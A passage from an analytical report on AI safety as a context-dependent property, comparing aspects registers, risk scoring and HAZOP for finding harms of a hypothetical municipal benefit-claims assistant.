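The case for deriving requirements from context is strongest if a model's safety can't be measured apart from the context in which it is used. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) take nearly that position in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, safety questions about AI are meaningful only when they specify a context.

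Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which an attacker emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link. The email's text may be an ordinary reminder about a project deadline, while the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem with disinformation, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

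They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Testers who play the attacker should aim to warn early about what attackers can now do, since any model can be misused. They also think outsiders should lead these tests, because a developer that finds a misuse it can't prevent would have to admit that it released the model anyway.

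The essay mostly concerns misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which a model should refuse to produce because it is harmful however it is used. They first listed intimate images made without consent as well, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured agreed.

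Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment. O'Keefe writes that choosing well takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either level don't help.

The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider work on models useless, and O'Keefe accepts that some safeguards belong in the deployment. They differ partly because they answer different questions. Whether a particular email does harm depends on its context, but a developer can still reduce total harm by changing the model, even crudely. If the model regularly misread handwritten figures, for example, the company could correct the fault once for every customer, though it could not correct the city's address records.

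European legislators have since combined both levels. The preamble to the new prohibitions lists possible safeguards against intimate images. Some change the model, such as cleaning its training data and training it to refuse, while others surround it, such as filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. This supports O'Keefe's view of where to intervene. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that many developers accept a blanket refusal to generate nudes, because refusing harmless requests does less harm there than it would with email.

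Developers can also give a system some of the context it lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users get answers that could be used for good or harm. A registered biologist might receive help that an unverified user would not. The proposal is only a high-level framework, and a verified user can still lie about a project.

### One model, several sets of instructions

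Narayanan and Kapoor argue from examples. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, offer a formal argument and some measurements. They ask about alignment, which here means how well the system serves and supports the people who use it. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (the instructions, memory, document search, screens and tools around the model) and C is the deployment context, including users, task and oversight. An evaluator who knows only M can't work out B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

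They illustrate this with two versions of a medical adviser built on the same model. One version sends the model a question about a drug interaction and returns the first answer. The other has instructions to ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before recommending anything. A test of the model alone would give both versions the same score.

Vishwarupe and colleagues then audited 16 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Two trained coders rated each one on eight aspects of interaction. None scored whether the system helps users check its answer, for example by giving sources or admitting uncertainty. One gave partial credit for letting users steer how the model reaches an answer, and the rest gave none. Because the coders worked from the benchmarks' documentation, the audit can identify gaps in the tests but not how much those gaps matter.

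In a separate experiment on that point, researchers gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the prompts left out information that a good answer would need. Two raters, who didn't know which instructions the models had received, scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how much it helped the user check it. The table shows the average scores for the 12 incomplete prompts.

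| Model | Plain instructions | Ask for missing details first | Propose a plan first | Help the user check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With Claude Opus 4.7, the instructions raised the score from near the bottom of the scale to the top in all 12 transcripts. The same instructions had no measurable effect on GPT-4o, a much older model, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest with plain instructions, although its differences were not statistically significant. So a city can't predict how its assistant will behave from the model alone or from its own instructions alone. If the city wanted every recommendation to point to the payslip and the rule behind it, it would have to test that with the model it uses, and again when the supplier replaced the model.

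The experiment is small and covers only part of the formula. It varied the model and the instructions, but it involved no real users or institution and did not measure harm. The raters judged whether an answer offered help with checking, but a hurried caseworker may ignore such help.

Nor does the result undermine the tests that developers use for capability thresholds. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI as systems, not just models*, points out that those tests already measure systems, because evaluators try different instructions and tools and report roughly the best score they can get:

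reported score of model m ≈ the highest score of any system s built on m

That figure helps estimate how much help a determined attacker could get. It is of little use for assessing the benefits office, where the city runs a particular system that nobody has tuned for the highest score.

### Problems with starting from context

The capability route exists partly because a general-purpose model has no single context, which also complicates legal classification. An assistant that writes poems, plans holidays and summarises contracts can also assess a benefit claim. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this by looking at how the provider presents the product. If the provider describes it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended and the system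 as high-risk, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable given the system's capabilities. The rule is based on purpose, but it therefore depends partly on what the system can do. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

*Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a client briefing from the law firm Paul, Weiss, advises providers of language-model interfaces and agent platforms to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts. Many general assistants could then have the same exclusions, while customers go on using them for whatever they like. A caseworker, for example, could still paste a claim into one.

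The Act partly covers this case, since anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The Omnibus also requires the original provider to help the new one with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A supplier can therefore avoid both the duties and the obligation to help by excluding high-risk uses, and the city may then have to document a system it didn't build.

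Providers can also use descriptions of purpose to evade requirements, because they classify their own systems, subject to checks by the authorities. A provider could call the assistant a "document organiser" and claim the exemption for preparatory work. Under the Commission's draft, a disclaimer alone is not enough to exclude a use that the product's examples or marketing promote. But the Omnibus also removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the public register entry for exempted systems. The authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but a claimants' charity reading the register would see only which exemption the provider chose, without the reasons.

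The way a system is used can change even when everyone describes it honestly. Eight caseworkers with 20 claims each have about 21 minutes per claim in a seven-hour day. If the city cut the team to four, each would have about 10 minutes per claim and would probably check less. The model, the software and the declared purpose would stay the same. The city would have to notice that its impact assessment no longer described its oversight, and update the assessment. Terren considers the Act's monitoring after release too narrow for such changes, because providers run most of it and it concentrates on technical compliance and serious incidents.

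A list of uses can omit things just as a list of capabilities can. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, did not specifically prohibit "nudification" apps, and legislators amended it two years later after such tools had spread. The preamble to the Omnibus includes an example of another gap, apparently unintentionally. Its example of bias outside high-risk systems is software that scores applications for public permits and licences, which can restrict people's rights. A city could use nearly the same assistant for housing benefit and taxi licences but have Annex III duties only for the first, although a driver refused a licence also loses an income. The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses to it, but it would usually do so only after a use had caused harm.

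An inventory of one office avoids this last problem because the analyst lists what is there whether or not a law mentions it. It takes more work, and its results apply only to that office.

### Contact points and what goes wrong at them

Even a complete inventory lists where the system interacts with data, people or other software, but not how those interactions could fail. The benefits office's inventory correctly records that the assistant reads the contact details on file, sends messages without approval and can recommend suspension. All three play a part when a mother loses her rent money because a request went to an old email address. The inventory does not show that the address might be out of date or that the office would treat her silence as a refusal to cooperate.

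An experienced caseworker might see the danger straight away, but a contractor who had never worked with claimants might miss it. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to identify foreseeable risks but doesn't prescribe a method for finding them. The analyst can't think through every combination of contact points, because ten of them already make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The analyst therefore needs a procedure for choosing which contact points to examine and a set of questions to ask at each one.

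## Listing and ranking contact points in an aspects register

An aspects register is a table that lists the points where an organisation's work touches the outside world, the effects of each point, and a rating of how much attention each one needs. Companies use registers to manage their effects on the environment, mostly under the international standard ISO 14001. Whitby (2023), in *How to create an environmental aspects and impacts register*, put the number of ISO 14001 certificates worldwide at more than 360,000. A register doesn't require a diagram of the system or an account of how it might fail, so a benefits office could start one in a spreadsheet.

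### The register in environmental management

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of its environmental management standard on 15 April 2026, according to the certification company DNV. The final draft of that edition, *Environmental management systems* (2026), defines an environmental aspect as any part of an organisation's activities, products or services that interacts or could interact with the environment. It defines an impact as a change to the environment, good or bad, that results at least partly from an aspect.

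In a care home's laundry, for example, washing sheets is an activity. Its aspects include burning gas to heat the water and sending detergent down the drain, and the impacts are a warmer climate and a dirtier river. Unlike a hazard, an aspect need not be dangerous, and most are part of routine work.

The Canadian standards organisation CSA Group divides the work into four steps: choose an activity, list its aspects, list the impacts of each aspect, and judge how significant those impacts are. The team repeats these steps for every activity within the scope of its environmental management.

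The previous edition of the standard, ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2015), requires organisations to consider planned changes, abnormal conditions and foreseeable emergencies as well as normal operation. Its guidance adds start-up and shut-down. The laundry's boiler may burn more gas while it warms up, and a drum of bleach could split beside a drain. Organisations must also include aspects that they can influence but not control. For example, the care home can influence how its detergent is made by choosing the supplier.

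The 2026 edition keeps this approach. ISO describes the transition as evolutionary for most organisations. DNV's *New edition of ISO 14001 released* lists a stronger emphasis on the product's whole life cycle when identifying aspects, and new requirements for planning changes. Companies certified under the 2015 edition have until May 2029 to move to the new one.

Each organisation chooses its own criteria for significance, such as how often an aspect occurs or how severe its impact is. Legal duties and neighbours' complaints can make an otherwise minor aspect significant, but under the 2015 guidance, organisations should not use such considerations to downgrade an aspect with a significant environmental impact. The US Environmental Protection Agency's scoring aid starts with the law and the site's own policy. EPA suggests scoring any aspects still undecided from 1 to 5 on nine factors, including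 scale, severity, probability and duration.

The organisation then sets controls for the significant aspects. It might stop an activity, replace a material with a safer one, or change how staff work. It must also plan how to respond to emergencies and test the plan where practicable.

### A register for the benefits office

To use a register for the benefit-claims assistant, the city would list effects on claimants and other people instead of on air and water. This is a fairly small change, because ISO's definition of the environment already includes humans. The University of Bristol's list of aspects has an entry for noise, smells and glare that disrupt people's lives and work.

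Even so, nobody appears to have published an aspects register for the harm that AI systems do to people. Web searches in December 2026 found none, although some organisations may keep one privately. The closest match was an article by Huw Roberts that reviews how related industries deal with environmental damage, poor working conditions and data exploitation in their supply chains, and how well those methods are being applied to AI.

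ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025) has a misleadingly similar title. It is a technical report on matters such as computing workload, carbon, pollution and waste. It could help the city estimate the electricity used for each recommendation, but it does not cover what happens to a claimant who receives a wrong recommendation.

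The register below is an illustration with invented scores. Severity runs from 1, a few minutes' annoyance, to 5, the loss of a home. A 3 is a late payment or a private detail seen by the wrong person in the office, and a 4 is the loss of a month's income or health details disclosed to a stranger. Likelihood is 1 for less than once a year, 2 for a few times a year, 3 for monthly, 4 for weekly and 5 for daily. The city multiplies the two scores and adds a control if the result is 12 or more.

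| Activity | Aspect | Condition | Impact on people | Severity × likelihood | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the case file | Opens medical letters for benefits that don't depend on health | Normal | Caseworkers learn health details they don't need | 3 × 5 = 15 | Block access to these letters |
| Writing to claimants | Asks for documents that the claimant has already sent | Normal | A payment arrives a week or two late | 3 × 4 = 12 | Search the file again before each request |
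| Writing to claimants | Sends letters that mention an illness | Normal | A stranger at an old address learns of the illness | 4 × 3 = 12 | Keep health details out of letters |
| Advising caseworkers | Recommends suspension after 14 days without a reply | Normal | A household with a valid claim loses its rent money and then its home | 5 × 2 = 10 | None, because the score is below 12 |
| Advising caseworkers | Applies old rules after the benefit rules change | Abnormal | Eligible claimants lose a month's income | 4 × 2 = 8 | None, because the score is below 12 |
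| Running the service | Stops during a computer failure while deadlines keep running | Emergency | Claimants miss deadlines through no fault of their own | Not scored | Extend the deadlines and rehearse a paper procedure |

The emergency has no score because the city automatically treats it as significant. *Environmental life cycle assessment (LCA) as a tool for identification and assessment* (Lewandowska, Matuszak-Flejszman and colleagues, 2011) reports that companies often do this.

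### How scoring can mislead

Repeated requests for documents, which delay payments, score 12, while the suspensions that cost people their homes score 10. The cut-off falls between them, so the city would act on the requests but not on the suspensions. If the city had added severity and likelihood instead of multiplying them, both rows would have scored 7.

Neither calculation has a firm basis, because the numbers only rank the levels. A severity of 5 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is a quarter worse. The team could just as well have numbered the five severity levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. The suspensions would then score 10 × 2 = 20, and the repeated requests would stay at 12.

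Actual counts make the choice clearer. Suppose four households a year lose their homes because of suspensions, and repeated requests delay 52 payments. To rank the requests higher, the city would have to believe that 13 late payments are worse than one lost home. Some officials might defend that view, but nobody has to state it when the ranking uses multiplied scores.

Scores can put two risks in the wrong order even when the harm is easy to measure. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives the example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leak releases an ounce five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. The other releases 10 pounds once a week. Both could get the highest frequency rating, so the size of a single spill would determine which ranks higher. The second leak would then be rated a high risk and the first a medium risk, although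 the first loses five times as much fuel.

In the row about old benefit rules, the likelihood of 2 similarly reflects the number of rule changes, not the number of claims they affect. If caseworkers took three days to notice the mistake, the office would process about 480 claims in that time. If the change affected one claim in five, 96 households could get wrong advice from a single event, yet the row scores only 8. Adding a column for the number of people affected would show this.

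The severity scale can mix harm to outsiders with harm to the organisation. In *Environmental Aspects Evaluation* (2022), the company I'Anson Bros describes its highest level as severe, irreversible environmental damage, but also as national media interest and a loss of more than £50,000 with litigation certain. A city that copied this approach might give a low score to a mother's loss of her rent money if she never complained to a newspaper or hired a lawyer.

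Simple rules can reduce these problems. One company that Lewandowska and colleagues studied scored each aspect on legal requirements, outside interest and severity. An aspect was significant if its total reached 3, or if it scored 2 on any one criterion. The city could adopt a similar rule and add a control to every row with a severity of 5, however unlikely the impact, which would put the suspensions back on its list of work.

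### How consistently people rate significance

A scoring rule is useful only if different people would apply it in much the same way. EPA (2014) describes two colleagues who compare a company's energy use with a chemical it handles. One ranks energy use first because it affects the climate, and the other ranks the chemical first because it endangers workers. Their criteria differ, so EPA advises a company to agree on its criteria before rating anything. IEMA's *Adding weight* notes that significance depends on judgement as well as technical analysis, so people may still interpret the results differently.

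Lewandowska and colleagues reviewed the registers of 36 organisations in Poland and Germany and found that the share of aspects rated significant ranged from about 5% to 77%. The organisations did different work and chose their own criteria, so some of this spread is reasonable. Findings from a survey inside one company, the forest-products company Stora Enso, are harder to explain that way. Zobel, Almroth and colleagues (2002), in *Identification and assessment of environmental aspects in an EMS context*, found that the company identified and assessed its aspects in ways that others could not adequately reproduce.

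Lewandowska and colleagues also compared one manufacturer's scores with a life cycle assessment, which calculates environmental damage from quantities of materials, energy and waste. The manufacturer had rated 22 of its 84 aspects as significant. The researchers merged similar aspects and dropped those without usable data, then found four of the remaining 35 significant. The two methods agreed on only one significant aspect. The manufacturer had dismissed the aspect responsible for 48% of the calculated impact, giving it a 0 for severity.

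The life cycle assessment was also imperfect, because its calculation methods had no values for some common aspects, including smells, most noise and local water use. The result therefore shows that the choice of method can change the priorities, but not that the manufacturer was wrong about every aspect.

The most direct tests of agreement between analysts come from workplace safety and aviation. In *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, Carvalho and Melo asked 44 analysts to rate six risks in an airbag factory using four scoring methods. All 44 saw the same descriptions, pictures and videos. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was below 0.6 in most cases, a level they considered low.

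Five months later, 39 of the analysts rated the same risks again. Most of their new ratings also agreed poorly with their earlier ones, and analysts with more experience did not appear more consistent. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* reports low to moderate agreement among ten accident investigators at a large European airline who rated 12 real events.

None of these studies involved AI or benefit claims, but benefits staff would be making the same kind of judgement, often with less data than a factory has on its accidents. The city should probably ask several people to score each row separately and discuss large differences. It should also treat scores of 10 and 12 as too close to rank. Even if the scorers agree, they could all be wrong, for example by underestimating how many claimants have no savings.

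### Impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005

The closest established practice for AI is an impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems guidance on carrying one out. In the final draft, ISO/IEC defines the assessment as a formal, documented process for considering a system's impacts on individuals, groups and societies.

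A register has a row for each aspect, whereas an impact assessment usually covers a whole system. An organisation can, however, limit the assessment to one component. The city would describe the assistant's purpose, data, models and deployment environment, including the languages people use there. It would then identify the people affected, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures to deal with them. The standard also includes a template and a classification of harms and benefits. According to BSI (2025), the British standards body, the classification covers areas including fairness, reliability, safety and privacy.

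The assessment has a separate part for system failures and foreseeable misuse. The final draft defines foreseeable misuse as unintended use that results from readily predictable behaviour. In the benefits office, this could include a caseworker approving recommendations without reading them. A team that listed only the office's official activities might leave such misuse out of its register.

Both methods need updating when circumstances change. The draft advises organisations to consider a new assessment when the users, the data, the system's performance, its operating environment or the law changes, and to complete it before making the change. A cut in the number of caseworkers would be one such change.

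Organisations still have to judge what is significant. An organisation may use a short initial assessment to decide which systems need a full one, and it sets its own definition of "high-risk" for this purpose. A badly chosen threshold could exempt the whole assistant from the full assessment, a larger omission than the single row that a bad cut-off can hide in a register.

The city could use both methods. The register's rows would give it specific harms to enter in the assessment, and the assessment's list of affected people would show whether the register had left anyone out, such as landlords or former partners.

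### What a register finds and misses

A register's main advantage is its breadth. The people writing it go through every activity in the office, including dull ones such as asking for a payslip, whether or not they suspect a problem. Three people who know the office could probably draft one in a day or two, without access to the model's weights or an engineer who understands them.

The method also covers harm that occurs without any failure, such as harm from the assistant's daily reading of medical letters. The register lists that reading like any other aspect, and its high likelihood draws attention to it.

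But a register covers only the aspects its compilers include. In the Polish registers that Lewandowska and colleagues reviewed, outputs such as waste and emissions made up 74% of aspects on average, and inputs only 19%. The researchers suggest this is partly because laws regulate waste and emissions. Some companies listed used fluorescent lamps as waste but not the new lamps that replaced them. When the researchers added 18 missing inputs to the manufacturer's list, the total calculated impact more than doubled, and one of those inputs accounted for half of the new total.

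The benefits register above has the same kind of gap. It lists the letters and recommendations that leave the assistant, but not the contact details the assistant takes from the case file.

Adding a row for contact details would help, but it would not connect that row to the others. In the missing payslip case, the old address, the lack of a reply and the recommendation to suspend each have their own row or none, and each could get a low score because it is usually harmless alone. The city could link rows by hand, but the register does not show which of the many combinations to examine.

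Timing is also easy to miss. If the assistant sends a request on 20 December, the 14 days end on 3 January, and a claimant who was away for the holidays may not have opened the request. The row would still read "recommends suspension after 14 days without a reply", as it would for a request sent in March.

A register connects an aspect to its impact without explaining how one leads to the other. The impact "a household loses its home" could result from an old address, a full mailbox, a letter in a language the claimant can't read, or a reply that the assistant failed to match to the case. Searching the file again might find the unmatched reply, but it wouldn't help a claimant who couldn't read the letter.

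## Finding deviations from the intended design with HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works out how each part of a design could depart from what its designers intended, what might cause the departure and what would follow. An aspects register can record that a household may lose its home if its claim is suspended. A HAZOP can also trace how the office might suspend a valid claim. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) dates the method to the 1960s, at Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain. Engineers at a chemical plant know what should flow through each pipe, and at what rate and temperature, so they can list the ways the actual flow might differ.

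### Parts, intent and guide words

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the international standard for HAZOP, IEC 61882. The current edition is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), a British reprint of the first edition, describes four stages: the organisation sets the scope and chooses a team, the study leader prepares the documents, the team examines the design, and the organisation follows up the results.

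The examination starts from a diagram or description of the design, which the leader divides into parts, such as a length of pipe, a signal or one step in an office procedure. For each part, the team agrees on the design intent, meaning the behaviour the designer wants, and breaks it down into properties, such as what enters the part, what happens there and where the result goes. The team then applies a set of guide words to each property, and each pairing suggests a possible deviation.

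The table shows the standard's guide words applied to a hypothetical pipe that should carry 100 litres of cooling water a minute to a chemical reactor. The last column follows BSI's interpretation of them for computer systems.

| Guide word | Cooling-water pipe | Data or signals in a computer system |
|---|---|---|
| No | No water flows | No data arrives |
| More | 150 litres flow each minute | Data arrives faster than intended |
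| Less | 50 litres flow each minute | Data arrives more slowly than intended |
| As well as | Oil gets into the water | An extra or false signal arrives |
| Part of | The water arrives without its rust inhibitor | The data is incomplete |
| Reverse | Liquid flows back out of the reactor | Normally not relevant |
| Other than | A different liquid flows | The data is incorrect |
| Early, late | Cooling starts at the wrong time | Signals arrive at the wrong time |
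| Before, after | Cooling starts after heating instead of before it | Signals arrive in the wrong order |

If a deviation is credible, the team identifies its causes and consequences. It also notes existing safeguards, agrees on any action and names somebody to carry it out. Under BSI's edition, the team records a hazard even if an alarm or other protection already exists.

People new to the method often confuse a deviation with its cause or consequence. The consultancy Primatech gives the example of a worker replacing a check valve, which lets liquid flow in only one direction. Applying "reverse" to this step gives the deviation, a valve installed backwards. "Improper maintenance" would be a cause, and a blocked pipe would be a consequence. A team that started with improper maintenance might recommend training and overlook the option of a valve that can only be fitted the right way round.

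### A request for a missing payslip

In the benefits office, one part is the step where the assistant asks a claimant for a missing document. The city might state the intent as follows. Within one working day of finding that a claim lacks a required document, the assistant sends a request that the claimant receives and understands. If the document doesn't arrive within 14 days, the assistant recommends suspending the claim.

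The worksheet below is an illustration, and a real team would probably fill in more rows.

| Guide word (property) | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (message) | The assistant sends no request | It mistakes a bank statement for a payslip | The city refuses the claim for lack of evidence | The caseworker may check the documents | List incomplete claims that have no request on file |
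| More (documents) | It asks for papers that the rules don't require | It applies the rules for self-employed people to an employee | The claimant gives up, or hands over private papers needlessly | None | Check each request against a fixed list |
| Less (time to reply) | The claimant has fewer than 14 days | The count starts when a letter leaves the office | The claimant misses the deadline | The caseworker may allow extra time | Start the count on delivery |
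| As well as (content) | The message contains more than the request | The model draws on a medical letter in the file | Someone else in the household reads about an illness | None | Withhold medical letters from the model at this step |
| Part of (content) | The message names the document but not the month | The model shortens the text | The claimant sends the wrong payslip | The claimant can phone the office | Use a template with compulsory fields |
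| Other than (recipient) | The message reaches somebody else, or nobody | The address on file is out of date | The city suspends a valid claim and a household loses its rent money | A failure notice, if the email account has closed | Require proof of receipt before any suspension |
| Late (sending) | The request goes out a week late | The message service has stopped | The payment is late | Technical staff restart the service | Send staff an alert after one day |
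| Reverse (direction) | None that is credible | | | | None |

The guide word "other than" reveals the most serious hazard, which is that the message goes to an email account the claimant has abandoned. A closed account returns a failure notice, but an abandoned one may go on accepting mail for years. The case file then shows a request and no reply, as it would if the claimant had ignored the message, so the caseworker sees nothing unusual. The team didn't need to suspect the address beforehand, because the procedure required them to ask where else the message could go.

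"Reverse" reveals no problem here. The opposite of the city asking a claimant for a document is a claimant asking the city for one, which is ordinary correspondence. BSI expects some combinations to be empty and lets teams choose whether to record them. A full record takes more work than a list of problems, but it lets an auditor tell which combinations the team considered and found empty and which it skipped.

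The team would also miss how serious the wrong address is if it didn't trace the effects beyond the part it was studying. A lost message does little harm until a later step treats silence as a refusal to cooperate. BSI's edition warns that teams frequently fail to follow a deviation from one part into another. For serious hazards that involve several parts at once, it suggests other techniques, such as fault trees, which diagram the combinations of events that could produce one unwanted outcome. STPA examines such connections through the control loops between people and machines.

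### HAZOP for software and machine learning

Engineers adapted the method to software well before they applied it to machine learning. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes a study of a Korean reactor protection system, which shuts down a nuclear reactor when measurements become dangerous. Instead of single guide words, the analysts applied 20 longer prompts to each of 19 software modules, for a total of 380 checks. In the module that watches for low coolant flow, the prompt "wrong constant value" led them to a setting that, if too large, would delay the shutdown signal beyond the permitted time.

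Another of their prompts was "within range, but wrong", for a sensor reading that looks plausible but is false. The benefit-claims assistant could fail similarly by giving a well-written recommendation that cites a real rule that doesn't apply to the claimant.

Guide words for finished software don't cover the data and training that produce a machine-learning model. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called HILLS that includes them. The researchers tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-recognition model to find a dock. HILLS splits the system into three levels and applies guide words to each.

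| Level | What it covers in the vehicle | One deviation and its result | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The user, the hardware and data transmission | The camera data stops, the vehicle takes no action and the current pushes it off course | Acoustic guidance as a backup |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection, labelling, training settings and deployment | People label images wrongly, so the model recognises objects less accurately | Checks on the labels |
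| Inner machine learning | Stages inside the model, such as extracting features from an image | Unsuitable settings lead to wrong features and wrong outputs | Explanation tools that help locate the faulty layer |

Qi and colleagues redefined some guide words, so that "less" means too little data instead of too little liquid. They also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an outside attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (part of the data can't be labelled).

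They connect the levels by looking for matching words. For instance, "no localisation" at the lifecycle level might explain "no action" at the system level. They acknowledge that this works only if analysts happen to choose the same words. They also sketch a way to calculate how causes and safeguards affect one another, but its probabilities are illustrative.

Qi and colleagues worked through this case themselves, covered only the vehicle's perception, and did not compare HILLS with ordinary HAZOP. The study shows that analysts can carry out the method and illustrates the kind of entries it produces, but it doesn't establish whether HILLS finds more hazards than ordinary HAZOP or whether another team would get similar results.

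The city could analyse the system level itself, but it would need the model's supplier for the other two. The inner level would be difficult even for the supplier, because nobody designs a particular group of layers in a language model to notice missing payslips. Qi and colleagues allow analysts to skip the inner level if they have found and dealt with every hazard at the levels above, but analysts can't easily know when they have done that.

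### When the intended design does the harm

Qi and colleagues write that HAZOP assumes a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design. But a benefits office can do harm even when nothing deviates from that design.

Suppose a claimant's employer issues payslips on the last day of each month. The assistant asks for the new payslip on the 5th, and the claimant reads the message that day but can't get the document for more than three weeks. The 14 days end on the 19th, and the city suspends the claim. The request was correct, clear and punctual, and it reached the right person, so no row of the worksheet above would show a problem.

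A careful team might still apply "no" to the claimant's reply. It would then find that the design already responds to silence by suspending the claim. The team might even enter suspension in the safeguards column, since it stops the city from paying people who aren't entitled to the benefit. Khlaaf's warning about AI developers, that harm can follow when a system does exactly what somebody wants, applies to this team too.

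BSI's edition of the standard says the intent should be as correct and complete as possible, and expects the study leader to establish this before going ahead. But it treats verifying the intent as outside the HAZOP and refers readers to a separate standard on design review. A chemical company may well hold such a review. In the benefits office, the 14-day rule may have come from a manager with a processing-time target, and perhaps nobody has reviewed it since.

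### Applying guide words to the intent itself

The team could apply the guide words to the rule. With "more", it would ask what would happen if claimants had 28 days. With "other than", it could ask whether silence might mean something besides a refusal to cooperate, and with "as well as", what the rule does besides prompting people to reply. Any of these questions might bring up the employer who issues payslips once a month.

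However, guide words can only describe deviations from an intended design. In the cooling pipe, a flow of 50 litres a minute is a warning because engineers have worked out that the reactor needs 100. A 28-day deadline also deviates from the 14-day rule, but it might be an improvement. To judge whether it is, the team needs another standard, such as benefit law or a list of the harms that claimants want to avoid.

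Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, use people's expectations as that standard. Their X-HAZOP family of methods includes EHAZOP, for ethical hazards, and CHAZOP, for stories and other narratives. In EHAZOP, "late" and "less" mean later or less than the user expects, whatever the designer intended. A claimant might expect a phone call before losing a month's income. The city's rule deviates from that expectation even when the assistant follows the rule perfectly.

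The evidence so far is preliminary. Menon and Rainer tested CHAZOP on short fiction with 11 people in two workshops, and most thought it helped their creativity. Five people with backgrounds including ethics, safety and architecture used EHAZOP to examine Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen. They identified hazards such as deception, loss of trust and addiction to the robot. They also found two hazards missing from the usual lists, including erosion of the user's confidence.

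The five ran out of time before they had tried every combination. They believed they would have missed some of these hazards without the method, but no comparison group examined the same robot without guide words. Menon and Rainer had not finished analysing a second workshop, with school students. The guide words also need revising. EHAZOP's definition of "reverse" still refers to "the writer's assumed intent", a phrase apparently left over from the fiction version. It is also hard to tell "reverse" from "opposite".

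Expectations are also an unreliable standard for finding harm. Someone the office has treated badly for years may expect a suspension, so EHAZOP would not count it as a deviation. A former partner whose details appear in a bank statement may not know the assistant exists, and so have no expectations of it.

Applying guide words to the intent is therefore worth an hour of the team's time, but the limit remains because the questions help only when the team has an independent idea of what counts as harm. A team that already has a list of harms can ask directly whether the 14-day rule leads to any of them.

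### Vague intent, long meetings and missing people

Even the search for ordinary deviations depends on a precise statement of intent. If the city had written that the assistant "sends the request to the address on file", a message to an abandoned email account would have matched the intent, and the guide word "other than" might not have revealed the problem. The worksheet revealed it because the stated intent was for the claimant to receive the message.

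The intent is harder to state precisely for a language model than for a pipe, because "write a clear and polite request" doesn't separate right from wrong as "100 litres a minute" does. The city could specify features that it can check, such as the name of the document, the month and the deadline, but this would leave out whatever nobody thought to mention. For example, assuring a claimant that the claim will succeed would fall under the guide word "as well as", but the team would record this deviation only if somebody imagined it. Primatech reports that even teams in industry often pick properties from a checklist without thinking through the intent, and probably miss scenarios as a result.

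The work also takes a long time. Primatech estimates two to four hours for a part of moderate complexity. If the assistant had 12 such parts, the study would take 24 to 48 hours, or six to twelve four-hour sessions. BSI's edition calls for limiting the length of sessions because the results depend strongly on the team's alertness. Too much detail lengthens the study further, and *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) warns of a "combinatorial explosion" when analysts consider too many deviations.

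The leader can save time by choosing the useful combinations beforehand, which the 2016 edition of the standard describes as the general practice. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) recommends still letting team members suggest others. In the benefits office, a leader could drop "reverse" from the request step without losing anything useful, but dropping "other than" would make the team miss the most serious hazard.

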